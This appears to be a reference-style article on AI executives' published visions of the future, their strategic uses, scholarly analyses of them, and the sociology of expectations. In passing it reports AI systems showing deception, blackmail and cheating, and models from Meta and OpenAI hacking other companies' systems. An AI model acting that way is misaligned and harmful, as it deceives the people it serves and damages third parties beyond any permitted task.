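# The role of published positive visions in AI company strategy and advocacy

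## What is a published positive vision, and who writes them?

A positive vision is a published text that describes in some detail a desirable future that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would bring about. The best-known examples are essays and open letters by people who run AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. They write about cured diseases, abundant energy, growing wealth and more time with family. Most of these texts appear on personal blogs or company websites, and the writers' companies stand to gain if readers believe them.

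### Basic terms

Writers on AI usually say "lab" for a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. The word covers the whole firm, including its sales staff and lobbyists.

Superintelligence is AI that does better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Published visions often leave the word undefined. Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, declares superintelligence "now in sight" but never specifies what would count as reaching it, which makes the claim hard to check later. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is more exact. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has no body, but it can use a computer as a remote worker would, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and direct robots and laboratory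 equipment. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

A safety commitment is a lab's public promise to do, or not do, something to reduce the dangers of its models. One example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a plan for handling increasingly dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a new model called Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to the Platformer newsletter column *Superintelligence is a dragon*. The company tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that fell short of the new standard. Such delays make the promise a costly commitment, one that takes money, time or market position to keep and therefore gives outsiders more information than words alone.

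### How a vision differs from neighbouring kinds of text

Amodei set out to sketch "what a world with powerful AI might look like if everything goes right". That condition separates a vision from a forecast, which describes what its authors think is likely, whether or not they welcome it. "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a forecast. Axios' *Shield your eyes* summarised its two endings. In one, a race between the United States and China leads to human extinction, and in the other, caution prevails and an abundant future follows. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because visions contain predictions too. Amodei predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, but he chose to describe the good outcome and told his readers so.

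A product announcement describes something that people can use now or soon. In *Sora update #1*, Altman (2025) told users of OpenAI's video app that rightsholders would get finer control over their characters and that the company would somehow have to make money from the service. When he launched the app a few days earlier, he wrote that creativity might be about to go through "a Cambrian explosion", but this was one visionary sentence in a post about an app. Essays about the far future can also contain product news. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, observed that Altman's often contain hints of what OpenAI is working on next.

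Some posts are partly visions and partly announcements. In "Abundant Intelligence", from September 2025, Altman wrote that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI work out how to cure cancer. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) He then proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week and promised to discuss the financing later in the year. The post is closer to an announcement than to a vision, because most of it after the sentence about the cure is about the building plan.

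Mission statements are too short to count as positive visions. OpenAI's one-sentence mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can work at human level in many fields) benefits all of humanity. The sentence doesn't describe those benefits, so nobody can compare it with what happens.

A policy paper recommends particular measures to a government. On the OpenAI forum, a researcher who had worked on one said it was humbling to turn abstract ideas about economic impact and safety into concrete proposals for colleagues to debate. Visions can contain such proposals too. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, signed by Zuckerberg in August 2026, promises a personal AI agent for every person and asks the US government for faster construction of data centres, continued export controls on chips and looser restrictions on training data. It still counts as a vision because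 these requests depend on the future Zuckerberg describes, though without that description it would be a fairly ordinary lobbying document.

Amodei also wrote a warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He listed five dangers: the newcomers might have hostile aims, terrorists might use them, a dictator or a company might use them to seize power, they might wreck the job market, and the speed of change might destabilise society. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* called the 2024 essay a travel brochure and this one a survival manual. But both essays use the same definition of powerful AI and assume it could arrive within a few years. Axios noted that people who fear extinction and people who promise paradise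 agree about how extraordinary the technology is, while other experts dispute this and expect AI to change the world about as much as the personal computer or the internet did.

### The main texts and their authors

Altman wrote the earliest of the well-known essays, "Moore's Law for Everything", in 2021. Andreessen, an investor outside the labs, wrote the next, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in 2023. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, makes its money by backing technology companies. Six more texts followed over the next three years.

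Published word counts differ slightly. Axios counted 622 words in Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, whose body has 616; the title, signature and date would account for the other six. The figures for the two 2026 essays come from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, and from PPC Land, an advertising trade publication.

| Date | Text | Author | Words |
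|---|---|---|---|
| October 16, 2023 | "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" | Andreessen, Andreessen Horowitz | 5,152 |
| September 23, 2024 | "The Intelligence Age" | Altman, OpenAI | 1,132 |
| October 2024 | "Machines of Loving Grace" | Amodei, Anthropic | 14,700 |
| June 10, 2025 | "The Gentle Singularity" | Altman, OpenAI | about 1,740 |
| July 30, 2025 | "Personal Superintelligence" | Zuckerberg, Meta | 616 |
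| January 26, 2026 | "The Adolescence of Technology" (a warning) | Amodei, Anthropic | about 20,000 |
| August 10, 2026 | "The Future is for Everyone" | Zuckerberg, Meta | 6,542 |

Andreessen's firm promoted his manifesto. Five days after it appeared, he and Horowitz discussed it in a podcast episode, *Why It’s Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). They advertised the episode as a conversation about Andreessen's "new vision for the future".

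Altman publishes more casually. He posted "The Intelligence Age" on a personal site (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). *The Intelligence Age Altman Redacted by Grosser* (Grosser, 2024), which appeared three days after the date on the essay, removes most of the text and leaves phrases such as "dramatically more" and "and much more". Nearly 600,000 people read another of his essays, "The Gentle Singularity", according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026).

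Amodei said he wrote his essay because he talks about risk so much that people took him for a pessimist, and he wanted to correct them. He gave four reasons for having said little about the benefits before. He expected most of them to arrive anyway through market forces, whereas work on the risks could change the outcome. He also thought a company that praises its own technology can look like a propagandist. He disliked the way some AI leaders talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thought science-fiction trappings put ordinary readers off. The essay came out the same month as the 2024 Nobel Prizes, and Amodei mentions that the creators of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had just won the chemistry prize.

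One of those winners was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He is not in the table because he has shared his hopes for AI largely through interviews. Interviewers choose the questions, and his answers are scattered over many broadcasts and articles, so it is harder to establish exactly what he has promised. Less senior executives do write visions. Simo (2025) published *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* a few weeks before starting as OpenAI's head of applications. Some researchers who don't work for a lab also write them.

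Amodei published a 38-page warning in January 2026, the week after he attended the World Economic Forum in Davos. He wrote that he hoped to "jolt people awake". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* received a copy in advance.

Zuckerberg's texts follow the corporate calendar more closely. Field noted in *Mark Zuckerberg promises you can trust him with superintelligent AI* that the 2025 letter came out hours before Meta's quarterly earnings call with investors. The 2026 essay ended a campaign of almost three weeks. On July 23, Zuckerberg posted an optimistic statement with a video advertisement that accused other AI companies of spreading fear, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). He published an editorial, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* on July 28, and Meta issued the essay in eight languages on August 10. Chan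 and Ortutay's (2026) news report, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, ran under a headline that placed the essay days after a Meta model had hacked another company. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", although advertising had brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The timing and omissions suggest whom Zuckerberg wanted to reach, but they don't show whether he succeeded.

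Altman and Amodei had both spent years warning publicly that AI might kill everyone before they published their positive visions. In 2015 Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat" to human survival, a remark that a Platformer column cited when Zuckerberg's essay appeared. Zuckerberg, whom the same column calls a relative latecomer, writes against these warnings. He finds it surprising that so many AI developers speak of doom, and he wonders why anyone who believed in it would hurry to build the technology.

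### What the visions might be for

These authors have more money and better access to governments than almost anyone, yet they write manifestos, a form traditionally used by outsiders. Fast Company Middle East's *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos?* suggests they do so because they still need something from everybody else. The article distinguishes two claims that the authors tend to conflate. The weak claim, that existing AI is here to stay, is hard to deny. The strong claim, that superintelligence, vast construction and rapid adoption throughout the economy are inevitable, is false, because all three depend on investors, regulators and customers who could decide otherwise and whom the authors therefore need to persuade.

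A lab's most visible need is money. Axios wrote that if your industry requires hundreds of billions of dollars in new investment, "you may have no choice but to promise paradise". A lab also needs staff, and sought-after researchers may prefer an employer that talks of curing cancer. It needs laws that let it build data centres and release models, and it needs the public to accept rapid AI development. Andreessen made the most extreme argument for speed, writing that any slowing of AI will cost lives and that such preventable deaths are "a form of murder".

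Published visions may also do some good by holding the people who write them to their promises. A detailed public promise gives critics something to quote back, and Amodei, who writes that the risks are all that stands between humanity and a very good future, has given his own company a reason to spend money on reducing them. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg commits Meta to giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review each release against them. But he concedes in the same passage that Meta is a founder-controlled company, and a founder who controls the votes can replace the board.

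The other reading is that the visions are mainly rhetoric. Ars Technica wrote that many of Altman's statements resemble "pitches" more than attempts to think about the future. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, judged that Zuckerberg's policy proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". Amodei saw this danger for himself too, and wrote that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what you already own.

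Meta's record on open source, which means publishing a model so that anyone can download and adapt it, favours the second reading. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source necessary for a positive AI future (Fortune, 2025). In his 2025 letter he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced, and in 2026 he announced that it would "resume" releasing some open models, which implies that it had stopped. He promised AI for everyone in all three years, so the promise cannot have done much to determine the policy.

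Knowing that a writer is sincere doesn't settle which reading is right, since an honest believer can also profit from being believed. Better evidence would be a case where a lab kept a safety commitment to its own disadvantage, and did so partly because of its vision, not just because of a law or a security scare. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra meets the first condition. But the Platformer column attributes the slowdown to the Preparedness Framework and doesn't connect it to anything Altman had written about the future. The slowdown also came just after another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

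## What do the labs' essays promise, and how do they treat risk?

Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" is the most detailed of the labs' positive visions and contains the most doubts. Altman's two essays promise about as much in far fewer words, with only a few sentences on risk. Two scholars who studied these texts disagree about whether Amodei's doubts temper his optimism or only make it easier to believe.

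### "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei had said little about the benefits of AI before, but he wrote that "we need hope as well" because he thought fear would not motivate people enough. He assumes that powerful AI, his "country of geniuses in a datacenter", will arrive reasonably soon, and asks what would happen over the next 5 to 10 years.

Amodei rejects two extreme answers. The first is that AI will bring a "singularity", improving itself and transforming the world within days or even seconds. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the word with a 2005 book, according to Fortune (2026), and predicted human-level AI around 2029. Amodei objects that even a country of geniuses would have to wait for experiments to finish. The second is that superhuman intelligence would add very little, because a shortage of data or the slowness of society holds progress back. He finds this just as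 implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve faster.

To find a middle position he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei asks what would run short in the same way once intelligence was plentiful, and lists five things:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals don't grow faster for a cleverer scientist, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
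- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of technologies that worked but had less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears.
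- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these obstacles over time, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. But his list leaves out misalignment, the danger that worries many researchers most, in which an AI pursues goals people didn't intend. He assumes that the AI is aligned, and writes in a parenthesis that if it isn't, "we're back to talking about risks". His estimates of progress therefore apply only if the alignment problem is already solved.

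Amodei reaches the best-known estimate, 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10, through a series of guesses. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He argues that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. And because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many copies of an AI could work on them at once. Ten times the normal rate for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years of progress. The estimate depends on the factor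 of ten, which Amodei supports with examples and his own experience as a biologist rather than a model.

Amodei responds to the objection about clinical trials by arguing that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

From this he derives a list of achievements: prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He says the list will almost certainly be wrong in the details. Some rare cancers may remain, and existing damage from Alzheimer's may be hard to reverse. He calls the longer lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. But he concedes that the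 earlier gain came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, whereas the next would require slowing ageing, so the old trend is weak evidence for another such gain.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to the brain and expects cures for most mental illness. He is less sure about conditions that involve differences in brain structure, possibly including psychopathy.

He is even less confident about poverty, because economies depend on people and institutions as well as inventions. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's income per person at the time in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person for Africa, ten years of such growth would raise income to about $12,400, close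 to China's level when he wrote, but five years would raise it only to about $5,000, even if the population didn't grow. He adds that such gains won't happen by default, that corruption is an obstacle, and that some people may refuse the new technologies.

He makes no comparable prediction about peace and government. AI could help dictators with propaganda and surveillance as easily as it helps their opponents, so he thinks a good outcome depends on democracies getting and staying ahead. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly, keep key resources from its adversaries and share the benefits with countries that supported it. If that worked, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won the Cold War.

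The last area is work. Amodei expects people to stay employable for a while even if AI does 90% of a job, because the remaining 10% becomes more valuable. In the long run he thinks AI will be so good and cheap that this stops being true, and society will have to reorganise the economy. He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution. He admits that this part of the essay is short because he has no clear answers.

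### Altman's shorter essays

In "The Intelligence Age" Altman skips most of this reasoning. He writes that AI will help people solve hard problems, and VentureBeat quoted his largest examples, "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all physics". His main argument is that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, works and improves with more computing power and data. Morris reported his estimate that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away; 3,000 days would be a little over eight years. In a passage reproduced by the Chinese site Cyzone, Altman added that it might take longer but that he was confident "we'll get there", so no missed date could refute his prediction.

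Altman acknowledges risk in general terms, writing that the new age will bring "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges" and will not be "an entirely positive story". He adds that the upside is so tremendous that people owe it to themselves to work out how to handle the risks. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) quotes these sentences in full. Altman names one specific worry, jobs, but he expects most of them to change slowly and points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

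In *The Gentle Singularity*, nine months later, he gave more dates. He thought AI systems that could find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. His predictions rely on feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI research, and robots build more robots and data centres, until intelligence costs little more than the electricity that powers it.

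Altman's view of the obstacles is much simpler than Amodei's. He calls intelligence and energy the fundamental limits on human progress and says that with plenty of both "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. Amodei gives governance a whole section and treats it as one of the hardest problems. Altman also imagines doing a decade of AI research in a year, or even a month, which is 10 or 120 times the normal speed. Amodei guesses about 10 times for biology. The two estimates are compatible because much AI research happens on computers, but Altman doesn't say which other fields would have to wait for slower experiments.

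Altman treats risk more fully in this essay than in his earlier one. He admits that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, though he expects the world to get rich enough to try policies it could never have afforded before. He proposes that the industry first solve alignment, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any one person, company or country. His example of misalignment is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling against their long-term wishes. On paper, his plan makes safety a condition of spreading superintelligence, but he doesn't explain how anyone would know that alignment had been solved, or what OpenAI would do if a competitor skipped that step.

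Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thanked Altman for publishing the essay but accused him, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". In July 2026 Altman said that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about "the next thing" after superintelligence, Fortune reported.

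### A separate essay for the risks

Amodei took up the problem of unaligned AI in "The Adolescence of Technology", fifteen months after his first essay. He describes the earlier essay as a dream of a civilisation that had "made it through to adulthood", and says he now wants to examine the dangerous passage to that point. Unaligned AI, which he had set aside in a parenthesis in the first essay, is the first of the five dangers he discusses.

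He tries to discuss them without "doomerism", which for him includes thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way as well as believing that doom is inevitable. He also wants to admit uncertainty, and he wants governments to intervene as narrowly as possible because he thinks heavy regulation often backfires. He accepts that much stronger action may eventually make sense, but only with better evidence of imminent danger than existed when he wrote.

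Amodei uses the extra space to answer two opposing arguments about alignment. Some people argue that AI systems trained to follow instructions have no reason to rebel. He answers that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating. Others argue that training will inevitably teach a capable AI to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. He thinks they have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof, because real models are much messier than the theory. In his view, a system that is intelligent, persistent and hard to control is dangerous enough, even without a single story of how things go wrong. He calls misalignment a real risk with "a measurable probability", without giving a number, and says that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

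The essay also proposes solutions, which Kahn thought more worth reading than its warnings. In a late passage that the blogger cyanbane quoted, Amodei writes that those at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, and it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic.

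Amodei covered the benefits and dangers in separate essays, which let him go into detail on both, but neither essay weighs one against the other. Someone who reads only the essay on benefits learns what happens if alignment works, but not how likely that is. Altman's essays are much less detailed, but they discuss the promise and the risk together.

### Two studies of the texts

Emilio Barkett of Columbia University compared "The Intelligence Age" with "Machines of Loving Grace" using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording supports the power of the person using it. He treats the essays as attempts to create a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of a desirable future backed by institutions. He found four moves in both essays.

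One critic describes a move he calls self-exemption, in which a writer criticises grand predictions and then makes some. Amodei objects to AI leaders who sound "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Another move, teleological naturalization, presents business decisions as the natural course of history. Altman does this when he writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will", which treats the path as something that already existed.

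Barkett uses the term "qualified acknowledgment" for when an author admits a problem but immediately makes it part of the optimistic story, as Altman does with "but the upside is so tremendous". The remaining move, implicit indispensability, makes the company seem necessary without advertising it. Altman writes that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into computer chips, where "we" can mean either humanity or the firms that build AI. Neither author discusses revenue, investors or competitors.

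Barkett argues that two rivals with such different public images would not write such similar essays by choice alone, so the similarity must come partly from the position their companies share. That is possible, but two essays can't establish it, and he had no comparable company with a different kind of essay to set against them. He concedes that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the similarity. Altman's essay came out first, so Amodei could have read it.

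Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge used a larger sample and tried to quantify his findings. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) defines the doctrine as excessive trust in technology's superiority in solving complex social problems. He identified 19 powerful executives and investors, collected 32 texts in which members of the group discussed technology and society, and chose 14, two by each of the seven authors who had written most on the subject. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025 and include "The Intelligence Age" and "Machines of Loving Grace", but not Altman's later essay.

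He labelled passages in each text as supporting or opposing the doctrine. A promise of a utopian future counts for it, for example, and a proposal for a non-technological solution counts against it. He gave each kind of passage a weight of one or two, added up the results and adjusted them for length, so that every text had a "pro" and an "anti" total per 1,000 words. Two formulas turn these into scores:

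adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

Adherence is a text's pro total minus its anti total. Balance is the smaller total divided by the sum of the two, so it runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. Altman's "The Intelligence Age" has an adherence of 55.15 and a balance of 0.09. These scores imply a pro total of about 61.2 and an anti total of about 6.05, so the essay has about ten times as much weighted material for the doctrine as against it.

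The average text in the study has an adherence of 13.37 and a balance of 0.24, but the scores vary widely, from about −23 to 55. Pérez-Urbina reports the following for Altman, for Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and for the investor Vinod Khosla:

| Text | Date | Adherence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla, "AI: Scary for the Right Reasons" | 2017 | −0.94 | 0.49 |
| Khosla, "AI: Dystopia or Utopia?" | 2024 | 32.38 | 0.26 |
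| Pichai, "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI" | 2020 | −6.35 | 0.43 |
| Pichai, "The AI Action Summit" | 2025 | 28.83 | 0.18 |
| Altman, "Who will control the future of AI?" | July 2024 | 9.51 | 0.30 |
| Altman, "The Intelligence Age" | September 2024 | 55.15 | 0.09 |

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, but this may not mean that they became less cautious as the AI boom grew. Altman's score rose by 46 points in two months, possibly because his first text was a newspaper article about democracy and authoritarianism and his second was a positive vision. Pérez-Urbina himself warns that the audience and the occasion can affect the scores.

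He found that in 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted a risk and then managed it, justified it or explained it away. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, where he admitted no risks.

This sounds worse than it is because of how the scoring works. Admitting a risk earns one point against the doctrine, but proposing a technical solution earns two points in favor of the doctrine. A lab that admitted its models might deceive people and then proposed research on detecting deception would score as more devoted to technology than if it had said nothing, even though many critics want labs to do such research. Refuting an objection also counts as support for the doctrine, even if the objection was bad.

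Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that his weights are subjective and says the scores are a guide to closer reading, not an objective measure of anyone's beliefs. Small choices matter most in short texts. In an essay of 1,132 words, one extra passage with a weight of two moves the adherence score by nearly 1.8 points. Neither he nor Barkett studied readers, so their work can't show whether the essays persuade anyone.

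### Do Amodei's concessions change anything?

Pérez-Urbina puts Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" in a category he calls Benign Techno-Optimism. Amodei is enthusiastic about technology, but he denies that progress is automatic and takes non-technological solutions seriously. Barkett thinks Amodei's doubts do no "structural work". He offers a useful test: to matter, a concession should narrow the claims that follow, introduce real alternatives, or survive the rest of the essay.

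Amodei's concession about the speed of biology narrows his claim, but only slightly. After guessing at a tenfold acceleration, he asks why it shouldn't be a hundredfold. He answers that experiments take time and often have to follow one another, so he is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". This rules out the fastest version of the claim, but in the same sentence he says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which would be at least a hundredfold acceleration on average. The concession therefore limits how soon the progress could start arriving, but hardly limits how much there could be. Barkett quotes this passage as an example of numbers that only look calculated. He is right that no model lies behind them, but his quotation omits the explanation about experiments and stops just before the words "very skeptical".

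The passage on government supports Pérez-Urbina more strongly. Amodei sees "no strong reason to believe" that AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He presents it as something people would have to fight for rather than as a prediction, and he raises the real alternative of a world in which AI strengthens dictators. He writes that his strategy "could optimistically lead to" an "eternal 1991" but immediately adds that this would be very difficult, which conflicts with Barkett's claim that Amodei ends up presenting democratic values as eternal.

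Amodei's doubt weakens as the essay goes on. He suggests that AI may favour democracy after all, provided democracies control the most powerful systems. On the last page he writes that rule of law and democracy are "where humanity was already headed", at least as a statistical tendency, and that AI could get it there more quickly. That is hard to reconcile with "perhaps not even likely", and it is the best evidence for Barkett's reading. The entente strategy also supports his reading to some extent, because it requires companies in democratic countries, including Anthropic, to build powerful AI quickly.

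Pérez-Urbina describes the essay better, but Barkett is right about something in how it ends. Barkett also makes some slips. He attributes the phrase "quasi-religious" to this essay, where Amodei wrote "essentially religious terms", and he counts two mentions of Anthropic when there are at least four. The two scholars disagree less than their labels suggest, since Pérez-Urbina warns that even benign optimism could serve as a "strategic shield" against more radical criticism.

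### Sincere prediction or filtered story?

Amodei says he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely". In a footnote he imagines some readers finding them tame, and replies that "tame is good from a societal perspective", because people can only handle so much change at once. The footnote could mean that the future he expects happens to be bearable, or that he toned the story down to avoid alarming people. The text doesn't make clear which.

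Amodei chose what to include. He deliberately left out mind uploading (running a copy of a human brain as software), which he considers almost certainly possible in principle but unlikely within the 5 to 10 years his essay covers. This selectivity doesn't show that he disbelieves what he wrote. Barkett says the gap between Amodei's modesty and his predictions is not evidence of bad faith, and Pérez-Urbina limits his conclusions to what executives say in public.

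Altman's predictions are harder to test because so many of them are about how the future will feel. He expects living through the singularity to be "impressive but manageable", which no one can check in advance. His dated predictions are easier to test, and the one about novel insights in 2026 has held up, since Amodei had already reported in January of that year that models were making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. The larger promises will take longer to judge. Amodei's timeline of 5 to 10 years starts only when powerful AI exists, so his critics and supporters will first have to agree that it does.

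## How can a promise about the future change what people do now?

People can act on Altman's or Amodei's predictions without waiting for them to come true. An investor can buy shares this week because a company hopes to cure cancer in the 2030s, and a government can approve a power station for data centres that don't exist yet. The sociology of expectations is the study of such effects. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), one of the field's standard statements, argues in Barkett's summary that a promise can attract the money, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to come true.

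Researchers in this field usually treat a vision as a special kind of expectation. According to *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, a study of amateur biology, a vision gives a fuller picture of another world, including its government and values, and usually presents that world as desirable.

### The promise-requirement cycle

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people turn promises into requirements. He studied this in a research project at the chemicals company AKZO, in the field of membrane technology (filters for liquids and gases), and in the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

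Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a cycle that starts with a vague picture of a possible world. People who accept the picture work out what the technology would have to do, and those functions become the goals of a funded project. The project gives its members a "protected space", where they can work for a while without a finished product. Their results support a new, more specific promise, and the cycle begins again. The gap between promise and technology may shrink with each round, though Borup and Konrad add that it doesn't always.

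Competition speeds this up. A company that sees its rivals investing may join them for fear of being left behind, and others then take its investment as further evidence that the field has a future.

Moore's law is the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers came to use the prediction as a schedule. Firms that made the machines for printing circuits had to know years ahead how fine the lines would be, and a chipmaker that fell behind could expect a competitor to meet the schedule. *A prekompetitív innováció iparági szintű megszervezhetőségéről a Moore törvény története alapján* (Hronszky, 2013), a Hungarian history of the law, calls it a conscious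 self-fulfilling prophecy. The law helped the industry organise the early research that competitors can share, and a global technology roadmap later made this easier.

MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* gives the rate as a doubling of circuit density every 18 to 24 months. Over 40 years, doubling every 24 months multiplies density by about a million, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 100 million. But either rate was specific enough for an engineer planning the next chip.

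AI's nearest equivalent to Moore's law is a 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers on "scaling laws", which suggested that language models get better as they get bigger. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that the success of ChatGPT then reinforced this claim and made the grander visions more believable. Engineers at a lab can use a scaling law to decide how much computing power their next model needs. A lab's essay about curing diseases may help raise the money for that computing power, but it doesn't help engineers work out how much to buy.

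Vague promises can even hinder action. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examined two uses of nanotechnology, in electronics and in drug delivery. Open-ended promises influenced policy debates, but companies hesitated to invest in particular products because nobody had worked out what customers would want. The companies ended up waiting for one another. AI labs make promises at least as open-ended, but they already sell products, so their investors can see some demand.

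### How people revise their hopes in hindsight

In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) used xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people, to study what happens to a promise after it disappoints. In the early 1990s, new ways of altering animals' genes raised hopes that the human immune system would accept pig organs, and a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Brown and Michael later interviewed researchers, surgeons and officials, who found the old optimism naive. One prominent researcher had "never really quite understood why people were so optimistic".

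The interviewees disagreed about what to learn from the failed promise. A kidney surgeon blamed biology, calling it unnatural to put a pig's kidney into a human being, and expected the newer field of stem cells to move quickly. A biotechnology researcher blamed the need to raise money, which creates a "pressure" to "hype", and expected stem cells to run into the same obstacles. Anyone who compares AI with an earlier disappointment also has to choose between blaming that particular technology and distrusting scientists' promises in general.

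Brown and Michael explain part of the disagreement with the "certainty trough", an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People who do the research are uncertain because they know how much can go wrong, while opponents and competitors are uncertain for their own reasons. The most confident people are those in between, who use the knowledge but didn't produce it. A scientist who also runs a company can move between these positions, expressing doubt in the laboratory and confidence to investors. Amodei expresses both in "Machines of Loving Grace", which lists obstacles before making predictions about biology.

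Brown and Michael also point out that founders and investors bear different risks. Founders gain as soon as a promise raises the share price. If the promise fails years later, the loss falls mostly on investors, patients and governments, and by then the founders may have moved on. This is a good reason to distrust founders' promises, but the study was small. Brown and Michael also invited people to apply the story of early promise and later disappointment to newer fields, which may have encouraged some of them to see it there.

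### Imaginaries, vanguards and useful fictions

Van Lente's cycle explains how a promise becomes a project. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed a broader idea, the sociotechnical imaginary, in 2009 by comparing how different countries approached science and technology. Their concept adds values and institutions. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes Jasanoff's later definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". A country with a strong imaginary has a shared idea of what technology is for, and its ministries, schools and companies act on that idea for decades.

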